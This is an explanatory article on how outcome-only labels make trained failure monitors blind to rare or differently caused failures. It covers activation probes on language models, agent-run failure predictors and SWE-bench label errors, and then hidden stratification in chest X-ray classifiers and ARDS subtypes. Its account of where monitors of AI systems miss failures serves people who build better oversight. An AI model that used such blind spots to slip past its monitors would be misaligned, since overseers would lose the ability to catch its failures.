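# How outcome-based labels hide mechanistically different failures from trained monitors

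## Outcome labels and what a monitor learns from them

A monitor is a trained system that scores how likely a case, or one run of another system, is to be a failure. The case might be a chest X-ray, a language model's answer or a robot's attempt to pick something up. Many monitors learn from outcome labels, which record only how each past case ended, such as correct or incorrect, or passed or failed. These labels are easy to produce in bulk because an answer key or a test suite can generate them without anyone finding out what went wrong in each case. But they put all failures in one category, even those with unrelated causes, and a monitor trained on them can have a high overall score while missing almost all failures of one kind.

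A grader with an answer key marks a wrong quiz answer "incorrect" whether the model lacks the fact or has it and fails to use it. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has the fact when asked for the national animal of Greenland. After a few sample questions, it answers "Polar bear", which matches the answer key, but if the prompt opens with an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answers "Arctic fox". On about 31% of the questions in the same quiz collection, the model gave no correct answer in six attempts, and there it seems to lack the fact.

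Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested whether the same repair works on errors made despite knowledge and errors made from ignorance. They took the difference between the model's average internal state over correct answers and over wrong answers, and added it to the model's state while it was answering. This technique, called steering, brings in no outside information, so it should help only where the model already holds the fact. Across three models and four styles of prompt, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of the errors made from ignorance. They computed a separate steering vector for each kind of error, so the gap doesn't come from tuning the repair on the wrong kind. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found a wider gap with a simpler repair, a sentence before the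 prompt asking for factual and precise answers. It corrected 9–51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on model and prompt, and about 1–3% of the errors made from ignorance.

Two failures are mechanistically different when an intervention that repairs one leaves the other in place. Because the definition concerns causes, two such failures can look identical on the page. In practice the evidence is usually statistical. Steering corrected only about a fifth of the errors made despite knowledge, and it also corrected a few of the others, so the experiment separates the two groups of answers much better than it diagnoses any one answer. A group of failures that share a cause is a failure type. A label by cause records the type as well as the fact of failure. It must come from a person, an experiment, or a judge model, which is a language model that reads the record and assigns a label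 under written rules.

### Probes, thresholds and scores

Many monitors of AI systems read hidden states, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input or produces an output. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The plainest kind is a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{failure} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

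Here $h$ is the vector of hidden states at one layer of the network (4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B), $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the true label. Since the network computes its hidden states anyway, running the probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since deployed such probes.

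A probe for failed runs is similar. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that craft items in a text game or shop on a simulated website. After each round of a run, they fed the model's hidden state to a logistic probe trained to predict whether the run would eventually fail. Stopping the runs with high scores saved up to 60% of the generated text while letting about 90% of the eventually successful runs finish. Ruan and colleagues note that a run can be doomed because the model has misunderstood the task, reached a state it can't recover from, or begun to loop, but the training label is the same in each case. That may be fine for saving computation, because a doomed run wastes text whatever the cause. The shared label becomes a problem when somebody wants to repair the runs, or when one of the causes is more dangerous than the rest.

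The operator turns a score into an alarm by picking a threshold. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of successes that it wrongly flags. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pooled score is any of these figures computed over all failures together.

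A monitor with a high AUROC can still have low recall at a low false positive rate, and that recall is the more useful measure when false alarms must be rare. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Its mean AUROC was above 0.95 on their development datasets. On the test data, it detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate.

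### Two types of failure, one label

Suppose a monitor reads only two numbers per run. Successful runs follow a standard normal distribution, $N(0, I)$, centred on (0, 0). Failures have the same spread but come in two types. Type A makes up 90% of failures and is centred on (3, 0), while type B makes up the other 10% and is centred on (0, 3). Each type is easy to detect alone, since a probe along the direction from (0, 0) to that type's centre has an AUROC of 0.98.

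A failures and B failures both get the outcome label "failed". One simple way to build a probe from such labels is to subtract the mean of the successes from the mean of the failures and score each run by how far it lies along the resulting direction. The mean failure is 0.9 × (3, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 3) = (2.7, 0.3), so the probe's direction is about six degrees from the direction of A. The scores average 0 for successes, 2.98 for A failures and 0.33 for B failures, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

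The rest is arithmetic. If a type centres on $m$, the chance that a random member scores above a random success is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives an AUROC of 0.98 on A and 0.59 on B. A random failure is an A nine times in ten, so the pooled AUROC is the average of the two weighted by their shares:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 0.94$$

Because of this weighting, pooled AUROC is a poor way to detect that a monitor misses one type of failure. If a monitor is no better than chance on a type that makes up a share $p$ of failures, and perfect on all the others, its pooled AUROC is $1 - p/2$. A monitor can therefore score 0.99 while being no better than chance on a type that makes up 2% of failures.

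With the threshold set at a score of 2.33, so that the probe flags 1% of successes, it catches 74% of type A failures and 2% of type B failures. Pooled recall is 67%. Type B is a blind spot, meaning a failure type whose recall is far below the pooled recall.

If failures were labeled by cause, a developer could train one probe to detect A and another to detect B, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Together they would flag just under 1% of successes, as before, and catch about 67% of each type, so pooled recall would again be about 67%. The two monitors would look equal on pooled recall, and only recall by type would show that the one trained on outcome labels misses nearly every B.

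Medical imaging researchers call this effect hidden stratification, a term from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for linear classifiers, using a family of cases, also made of normal distributions, in which each class contains a hidden rare subclass. As the rare subclass's share α shrinks to zero, the accuracy of ordinary training on that subclass shrinks in proportion to α. Training that uses subclass labels and minimises the worst subclass loss keeps an accuracy of roughly 1 − α. Both methods use the same inputs and the same family of classifiers, and differ only in the subclass labels and the training objective that uses them.

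### What the score estimates

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the score equals the true probability of failure given the hidden states. With two types, that probability is a sum:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid h) = P(A \mid h) + P(B \mid h)$$

Outcome labels determine the sum but not its two terms. In the example, with equal numbers of successes and failures, a run at (2.5, 0) has a 95% probability of failure, and if it fails, the cause is almost certainly A. A run at (0, 3.23) has the same probability of failure, but because of B. A perfectly trained monitor gives both runs the same score, so an operator who gets both alarms can't tell from the scores which repair to try.

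The hidden states may well contain the missing information. In the 2024 work, Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort answers into correct, wrong despite knowledge and wrong from ignorance. It was right about half the time under mild prompts and 60–70% of the time when the prompt contained planted errors, compared with 33% for guessing. The classifier is far from reliable, but a score for "incorrect" alone discards even the partial information it recovers about the type of error.

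Developers often correct for imbalance between successes and failures. *ContactGuard* (2026), for instance, describes a robot monitor that estimates this same quantity, the probability of failure given a predicted hidden state, and weights the training examples so that the two classes count equally. This weighting doesn't correct for imbalance among types of failure, so in the two-type example, A would still outweigh B nine to one.

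### Would a better classifier do?

The probe above was a bad one because it used only the two class means. A better method would lose less of B, and it's worth working out how much less.

Linear discriminant analysis also produces a single direction, but it accounts for the spread of each class by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the average covariance matrix. The failures in the example spread widely along the line that joins A and B, so the method gives that line less weight and the probe turns towards B, to about 21 degrees from the direction of A. With equal weights for success and failure, the AUROC on B rises from 0.59 to 0.78 and the pooled AUROC from 0.94 to 0.96. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the new probe catches only 11% of B and its recall on A drops to 68%, so pooled recall falls even though pooled AUROC rises.

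A nonlinear classifier can do even better because it can flag a run that is far to the right or far up. With enough data, its scores would approach the true probability of failure, and no monitor can achieve higher pooled recall at a given false positive rate than one that uses that probability.

| Monitor, at a 1% false positive rate | Recall on A | Recall on B | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|
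| Difference of means | 74% | 2% | 67% |
| Linear discriminant analysis, equal class weights | 68% | 11% | 62% |
| Ideal estimate of the probability of failure | 74% | 46% | 71% |
| One probe per type | 67% | 67% | 67% |

A good enough classifier learns both types from outcome labels alone, which removes most of the blind spot, but some of it remains even in the ideal case. Because B is rare, a run has to lie further out in B's direction than in A's before failure becomes equally probable, and about nine-tenths of the ideal monitor's false alarms fall on the A side. That split is right if all failures are equally harmful, but not if missing a B does ten times as much harm as missing an A. A developer who has only outcome labels can't correct the split, because the data doesn't show which failures are more harmful.

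Real networks may also fall short of the ideal. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how a network trained on cross-entropy can reduce its loss using only some of the predictive features and never learn the others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates this with 250 features, one simple and 249 complex, each fully predictive. The networks relied only on the simple one. Scrambling the 249 complex features left the AUROC at 1.0, while scrambling the simple one dropped it to 0.5. This result doesn't transfer directly to the two-type case, where the features that reveal A don't help detect B. Some loss remains until the network also learns B's features, so training keeps some pressure on it to learn them. That pressure is weak when B makes up 10% of failures, and it may not be noticeable at 0.1%.

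Finer labels change which features a classifier learns. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) explains this with a classifier for cats and dogs. When the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the classifier can reach a low loss by learning only features that most cats or most dogs share, such as ear shape. Features peculiar to a subclass are common within it, so training with subclass labels picks them up about as easily as ear shape.

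### When rarity is not the reason

A monitor can also miss a type of failure because that type lies on the opposite side of the successes, coincides with them, is absent from the training data, or doesn't count as a failure under the label's definition. Small changes to the example produce each of these four cases.

If B is moved to (−3, 0), the successes sit between the two failure types. The probe now points toward A, and B's AUROC falls to 0.02, which means that a random B failure scores as safer than a random success 98% of the time. The pooled AUROC is still 0.89. Anyone who used low scores as a sign of safety would select for B failures, which is worse than just missing them. Two probes pointing in opposite directions would again catch about two-thirds of each type.

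This happens in real networks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and then tested them on sentences that contain "not". In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, from about layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0, which means the probes systematically took true for false and false for true. At those layers, the strongest truth-related direction flips its sign when a sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, the strongest direction works for both kinds of sentence, and a probe trained on the same data transfers well. The remedy can therefore be as simple as probing a different layer. Better training data can also help. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes generalise better after training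 on statements together with their opposites.

If B instead sits at (0, 0), exactly on top of the successes, its AUROC is 0.5, its recall at a 1% false positive rate is 1%, and the pooled AUROC is 0.93. No relabelling helps on these inputs. As Sohoni and colleagues point out, a classifier's output is a fixed function of the features, so the classifier must treat two groups with the same feature distribution the same way. Conversely, if a classifier does much worse on one subclass than on another in the same class, the two must be separable to some degree, so better labels could help. To detect a failure type whose features match those of successes, the monitor needs a different input, such as a later reading, another sensor or a rollout, which is a new continuation sampled from the model to test what would have happened from a given point.

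Something close to this happens early in the runs of coding agents, language models that work on a programming task over many steps. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) collected repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task and tested how well monitors separate the failed attempts from the successful ones. Early in the run, the AUROC within a task was 0.50–0.55, both for monitors that read the agent's behaviour and for probes on its hidden states. It improved later in the run. A range of methods therefore found very little difference between early failures and early successes, though this doesn't prove that the two are identical inside the network.

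Published monitors for such agents nonetheless report pooled AUROCs of 0.85–0.94, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues attribute most of this to task difficulty. In their example, an agent attempted two tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. Each run is then scored by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, regardless of what the agent did in that run. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 failure–success pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the failure scores higher. Another 18 pairs come from within a single task and tie, which counts as half, and in the remaining pair the success scores higher. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the AUROC within each task is exactly 0.5. On the full benchmarks, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different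 combinations of task and model, and this kind of score reaches a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945.

The two Django tasks also fit the definition of mechanistically different failures fairly well. A restart would probably repair the one failed run on the easy task but not a failed run on the hard one. The outcome label doesn't distinguish bad luck from a task beyond the agent's ability, and the pooled score mostly reflects the second. Some of the early accuracy of Ruan and colleagues' probes may also come from task difficulty. They never scored a probe on a task it had trained on, which rules out memorising tasks, but a probe can still pick up how hard an unfamiliar task is. This matters for deciding when to intervene. In replays with a fixed computation budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early helped only once the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84–0.93.

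The next variant leaves B at (0, 3) but removes it from the training data. The probe learns only from A and points straight at A, so B's AUROC is 0.5 and its recall is 1%. The figures are the same when B coincides with the successes, but this problem is much easier to fix because B is easy to separate from them, and a modest number of labelled examples would be enough. Tests on data like the training data don't reveal the problem, because they also contain no B, and the AUROC on them is 0.98.

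The Gemini probes had this problem with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe only on short prompts, then tested it on attack requests hidden among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens (word fragments). The probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Long and short attacks don't differ in cause as this section defines it, but a monitor can miss failures with a different cause in the same way. On the weighted error rate used to compare methods, this probe scored 3.5%, slightly better than a small Gemini model prompted to do the same job. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the misses on long attacks to 1.3% and the weighted error to 2.4%, though it made training 22 times as expensive. A redesigned probe, also trained without long prompts, missed only 3% of long attacks. So better data is not always the only fix for a missing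 type, but somebody has to know that the type exists before they can test either fix. A few examples can then help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues markedly improved a probe with as few as 32 samples of the data it would be used on.

Finally, the label's definition may count some bad outcomes as successes. If every B failure in the example is labelled "success", and there are equal numbers of true successes and true failures, the mean of the cases labelled "success" shifts towards B. The probe then tilts away from B, and B's AUROC drops to 0.42, slightly worse than chance. The developer would still measure an AUROC of about 0.98, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

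Software tests often pass flawed code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software tasks, counts an AI-written change as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. A monitor trained with test results as labels learns to score those rejected changes as safe.

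The same benchmark also fails correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. In one case, from the mathematics library SymPy, the task describes one bug in a function that computes modular roots, but the tests check fixes for three. OpenAI notes that models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. The label "failed" therefore covers both broken and correct code. Labeling failures by cause could separate the two, but it would not find the bad changes that passed, because nobody looks for the cause of a failure in a run labeled "success".

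## Collapsed lungs on chest X-rays

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on later X-rays. The term "hidden stratification" comes from a study of a classifier trained on the label "pneumothorax", which covered both patients with a drain and patients not yet treated. The classifier scored reasonably well overall but did much worse on the untreated patients.

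The images came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, released with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had extracted the labels for 14 findings from written radiology reports, and nobody had checked them image by image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019, fuller version 2020), by Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon and colleagues, examined a standard image network trained on these labels. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the network's errors by eye and noticed that pneumothoraces without a drain were unusually common among the missed cases. Oakden-Rayner then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain, so that the team could score the two groups separately.

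The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 over all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those treated with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. At a threshold where it wrongly flags half of the patients who have no pneumothorax, it missed 1% of the treated cases and 15% of the untreated ones. According to the paper, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall AUROC mostly reflects performance on treated patients.

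These figures are slightly inconsistent. If both groups share the same comparison patients, the pooled AUROC should be the average of the two groups' AUROCs weighted by group size, or 0.91. The true share of drains may be lower. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, count drains in 63% of the pneumothorax images in the dataset's official test set, which would give 0.88. The share of drains doesn't affect the gap between the two groups.

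The untreated group matters most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while patients with a drain have already had theirs found and treated and are at little further risk from it. A hospital would want the classifier mainly to find cases its staff haven't noticed, but the classifier detects those worst. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a regulator could easily approve such a model on its pooled score, because the test images reflect the real mix of patients with the condition.

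### How the classifier came to rely on the treatment

Training on cross-entropy rewards any feature that predicts the label, and a drain predicts "pneumothorax" well. A drain is also easy to see, whereas a small pneumothorax can be so faint that radiologists commonly miss it. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) add in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* that these datasets have no separate label for drains, so training does not teach the model to distinguish the device from the disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images labeled positive were taken after treatment. If the lung has re-expanded by then, the drain may be the only visible evidence for the label.

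Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that untreated pneumothoraces may be smaller and harder to see, in which case the classifier would do worse on them even if it ignored drains.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, provide evidence against this. They trained linear probes on the outputs of eight large image models, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 for pneumothorax. Among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces by area, two of the probes had a recall of 0.967 and 0.956 when a chest tube was present, but no probe did better than guessing without one. They also trained networks to outline the pneumothorax, which spotting a tube does little to help. These networks did poorly with or without a tube, and the best network's outlines were slightly worse when a tube was present. So the small pneumothoraces with tubes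 don't seem to have been easier to see.

Kina and Petersen (2026) tested the reliance on drains more directly in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They trained a network on a dataset in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of patients without a pneumothorax did not. On cases that fit this pattern, the network's AUROC was 0.995. On cases that break it, which are patients with an untreated pneumothorax and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.23, so the network ranked the patient with only a drain above the patient with an untreated pneumothorax about three times in four.

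Kina and Petersen repaired much of this without retraining the network. They converted its scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. The AUROC rose to 0.73 on the pattern-breaking cases and fell to 0.73 on the others. This conversion leaves the order of patients within each group essentially unchanged, so the original scores must already have carried information about the lung itself, which the effect of the drain had obscured. To use this method, the operator has to know whether each new patient has a drain. The test set had only 100 images.

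Other researchers have reproduced the original gap with drain labels from different sources. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) used labels from two data science students and found the same pattern on a second dataset, CheXpert from Stanford. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the gap on the NIH images with labels from an automatic drain detector.

The gap isn't always large, though. Pedersen and colleagues trained probes on MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical text, and measured an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weaker evidence against a shortcut than it looks, because they also split the patients without a pneumothorax by drain and so never compared a patient with a drain to one without. Their test therefore can't detect the error that Kina and Petersen measured, where a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax scores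 higher than an untreated patient with a pneumothorax. The drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax were also unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of these images, and three were labeled "no drain" although a drain was visible.

### Labels that separate the drain from the disease

The best evidence that better labels help comes from Annalise CXR, a commercial system whose developers trained it on 124 separately labelled findings, including drains. Seah and colleagues tested it on 2,557 X-ray studies that three chest radiologists had labelled. For ordinary pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain. The second figure compares patients without drains only with one another, so a classifier that depended on drains couldn't have scored that high.

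It's less clear whether the extra labels produced this result. Seah and colleagues did not train the same network without them, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The company also funded the study and employed most of its authors, though Oakden-Rayner, a co-author, declared no competing interests. Of the four subgroups tested, only patients who weren't upright were missing from the 124 findings, and that subgroup had the largest drop, to 0.968. This suggests the labels helped, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see in a patient who is lying down, so Seah and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial.

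Another remedy is to mark where the pneumothorax is in each training image. The European Society of Radiology's *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a study in which this improved accuracy and reduced the influence of chest tubes.

### Three ways to find a hidden group

Oakden-Rayner found the drain problem by auditing errors, which means looking through a classifier's mistakes for anything they have in common. The auditor doesn't have to guess in advance which groups matter but does have to recognise the pattern, and a rare group may contribute too few errors to stand out.

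The alternative, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, is to list the important subgroups beforehand and have a person label them in the test set. This can only reveal subgroups that somebody thought to list, and labelling every possible one is impractical. They applied the method to a hip-fracture classifier with an AUROC of 0.994, and to a network they trained to sort bone X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal".

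| Label | Subgroup | Share of the label | Measure | Whole label | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Subtle fractures | 6% | Recall | 0.981 | 0.900 |
| Hip fracture | Cervical fractures (neck of the thigh bone) | 13% | Recall | 0.981 | 0.911 |
| Abnormal bone X-ray | Implanted metal | 11% | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Abnormal bone X-ray | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.76 |

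The hip classifier shows that a model with a high AUROC can still have much lower recall on one subgroup. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but, judging by these recall figures, roughly a third of the misses. The differences between the hip subgroups were statistically significant for recall but not for AUROC, so a team that compared only AUROCs would have missed the problem.

The third technique is clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar images without using subgroup labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took all test images with one label, clustered them by the features in the network's last layer, and compared the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person looking at the two clusters side by side would probably notice the difference.

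Clustering failed on the bone X-rays. Degenerative disease was the subgroup with the worst AUROC, but it made up only 12% of the high-error cluster, compared with 8% of the low-error one. Clustering can therefore support an audit, but finding no suspicious cluster is weak evidence that no hidden group exists. Algorithms built to discover subgroups have since improved on this simple version.

### Which groups suffer

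Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that a model tends to do badly on a subgroup that is rare, has subtle visual signs, has noisy labels, or lacks a misleading correlate that the other cases have. A misleading correlate is a feature that correlates with the label but isn't part of the disease, such as a chest drain.

They tested rarity and noise on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five equally common subclasses. A network trained only on the broad classes could be more than 30 percentage points less accurate on the worst subclass than on its class as a whole. When the team shuffled the subclass labels within each class, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance explains only part of the variation.

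They then removed three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, but accuracy on the broader class that includes them fell only from 87% to 82%. In both cases, accuracy on the broad class reflected only a small part of the drop in the subclass.

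The medical results are harder to attribute to a single trait because the traits occur together. Subtle hip fractures are also rare, and untreated pneumothoraces are in the minority, are often subtle and lack the drain. The bone X-rays show that performance can be poor even on a common subgroup, since degenerative disease was the most common of the labelled subgroups and had the lowest AUROC. Its signs are subtle, and the original radiologists had marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal, perhaps because the finding is seldom important. Rarity also isn't enough to cause poor performance. Implanted metal was the rarest of the three labelled subgroups, and its labels were less accurate than those for fractures, but it had the highest AUROC, presumably because metal is so bright on an X-ray.

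### Appearance and cause

A subgroup of images can share a visible feature, such as implanted metal or a faint fracture line, or it can share a cause, which may leave no visible trace. Labeling pneumothorax by cause would separate lungs that collapsed after a rib fracture from those that collapsed after chest surgery.

Grouping patients by whether they have a chest drain splits them by how their X-rays look. Two patients with the same injury end up in different groups if a doctor has treated only one of them, so the drain indicates the stage of care, not why the lung collapsed. The case therefore shows that one label can hide a group the model classifies poorly, but it's only an analogy for failures with unrelated causes.

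The idea of mechanistically different failures applies better to the classifier's own errors. The label "missed pneumothorax" would cover both errors that come from reliance on drains and errors where the pneumothorax is too faint to register in the network's features. Kina and Petersen's conversion corrects the first kind but presumably does nothing for the second.

A visible difference is also much easier to label. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina et al., 2023) provides drain labels by non-experts for 3,709 of the NIH images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that an AI coding agent designed and that was trained in 30 minutes on one graphics card. It found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The difficult step was noticing that drains mattered, but labelling is likely to be difficult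 too when the groups differ only in cause.

### Hidden groups in newer classifiers

Hospitals usually check a classifier's performance by age, sex and other recorded attributes. Recent studies suggest that this misses many failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the recorded attributes, and *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that clustering found groups of chest X-rays with under 60% accuracy, while most groups reached about 90%. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* also describes models that have good overall accuracy but perform very poorly on particular findings.

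*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier for enlarged hearts on 223,228 chest X-rays. The classifier's recall ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups based on recorded information, and from 0.10 to 0.98 across 15 groups found by clustering. The group with the lowest recall consisted largely of men with a high body mass index.

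The method itself produces part of that spread. The clustering used the classifier's own scores as an input, so it tends to group high-scoring images together, and such a group almost automatically has high recall at a fixed threshold. AUROC is less affected by this, and it differed significantly in only one of the 15 groups. The clusters were still useful. One of the worst contained many patients with pacemakers, and retraining the classifier to perform better on that group raised its balanced accuracy on pacemaker patients from 70.0% to 73.2%, though only 200 test images had pacemaker labels.

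In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that clustering on embeddings, the hidden states a network uses to summarise an image, misses a class of failures. Training pushes a network to filter out differences that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as the noise of a particular X-ray detector. If the embedding has lost that information, clustering can't recover it, even when the noise caused the error.

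They work from the image itself instead. A Fourier transform $F$ splits an image into patterns of different frequencies, where low frequencies are broad shading and high frequencies are fine edges and noise. For each frequency $r$, they average the strength of the patterns over all directions:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{|\Omega(r)|} \sum_{(u,v) \in \Omega(r)} |F(u,v)|$$

Here $\Omega(r)$ is the set of patterns with frequency $r$. The curve depends on things like sharpness, detector noise and image processing. The method clusters images whose curves have a similar shape and puts those that fit no sizeable cluster into an outlier group.

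Halimi and colleagues trained classifiers for three findings on CheXpert and tested them on three other datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, the AUROC was lower on the outlier group than on the full test set, by up to 0.21, and in the other two it was slightly higher. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, the outlier group had an AUROC of 0.645, while the groups defined by age, sex and view all had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.87. On CheXpert, the classifiers did about as well on the outliers as on the rest, which suggests that the drop comes from frequency profiles missing from the training data.

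This is decent evidence that frequency content reveals failures that recorded information misses. The claim about embeddings is less well supported, because Halimi and colleagues never ran embedding clustering on the same images. They compared their method with two detectors of unusual images. AUROC on their method's outlier groups differed from the overall AUROC by 0.103 on average, compared with 0.077 and 0.053 for the two detectors.

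Bissoto and colleagues' results also count against a strong version of the claim. They clustered images by their embeddings, and the clusters were most strongly associated with how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side. However, the embeddings came from a general model trained on ordinary photographs, which had not learned to ignore anything for this diagnosis. The view is also a much coarser property than detector noise, so the argument could still hold for fine detail in a classifier's own embeddings. The clustering that separated the drains did use the classifier's own features, but the classifier relied on drains, so training would have preserved that information.

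## Acute lung failure and sepsis: one diagnosis, several diseases

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a sudden and often fatal failure of the lungs to get enough oxygen into the blood. Doctors diagnose it when an X-ray shows cloudy areas in both lungs, blood oxygen is low for the amount of oxygen the patient is breathing, and heart failure isn't the main cause. Pneumonia, inhaled stomach contents, a serious injury or an infection elsewhere in the body can all cause it. Similarly, doctors diagnose sepsis when the body's response to an infection is making organs fail. Both definitions rest on signs and severity, so patients whose organs are failing through different biological processes get the same diagnosis.

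Sorting X-rays by chest drain separated patients only by appearance. ARDS researchers sort patients largely by the chemistry of their blood and then check whether the groups need different treatment, which is much closer to a label by cause. Their practical reason is that no drug has yet proved effective against ARDS outside COVID-19. Reddy, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)*, think this is probably because trials mix patients who respond to a drug with patients who don't. *One syndrome, many diseases* makes the same point about drugs that act on a single biological pathway. If that pathway drives the disease in only some patients, the drug's average effect shrinks.

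### How latent class analysis finds groups

Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues (2014), in *Subphenotypes in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, looked for hidden groups with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts patients by their measurements without any group labels. They used data from two American trials. ARMA compared smaller and larger ventilator breaths, and ALVEOLI compared higher and lower PEEP, the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. They analyzed 473 ARMA patients and all 549 ALVEOLI patients, leaving out the 429 ARMA patients on larger breaths because that treatment itself raised mortality.

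The inputs were about 35 measurements from before the trials assigned any treatment. They included age, heart rate, blood pressure, the use of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and eight blood proteins, such as interleukin-6, which rises with inflammation. The model treats the patients as a mixture of $K$ classes:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j} f_{jk}(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is a patient's value on measurement $j$, $\pi_k$ is the share of patients in class $k$, and $f_{jk}$ is the distribution of measurement $j$ within that class. This distribution is usually a normal curve for a continuous measurement and a single probability for a yes-or-no measurement. Multiplying the terms assumes that the measurements are independent within a class. The fitting algorithm starts with a guess at the shares and distributions and calculates how probable each class is for each patient. It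 then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the shares and distributions, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

A patient's class probability follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j f_{jk}(x_j)}{p(x)}$$

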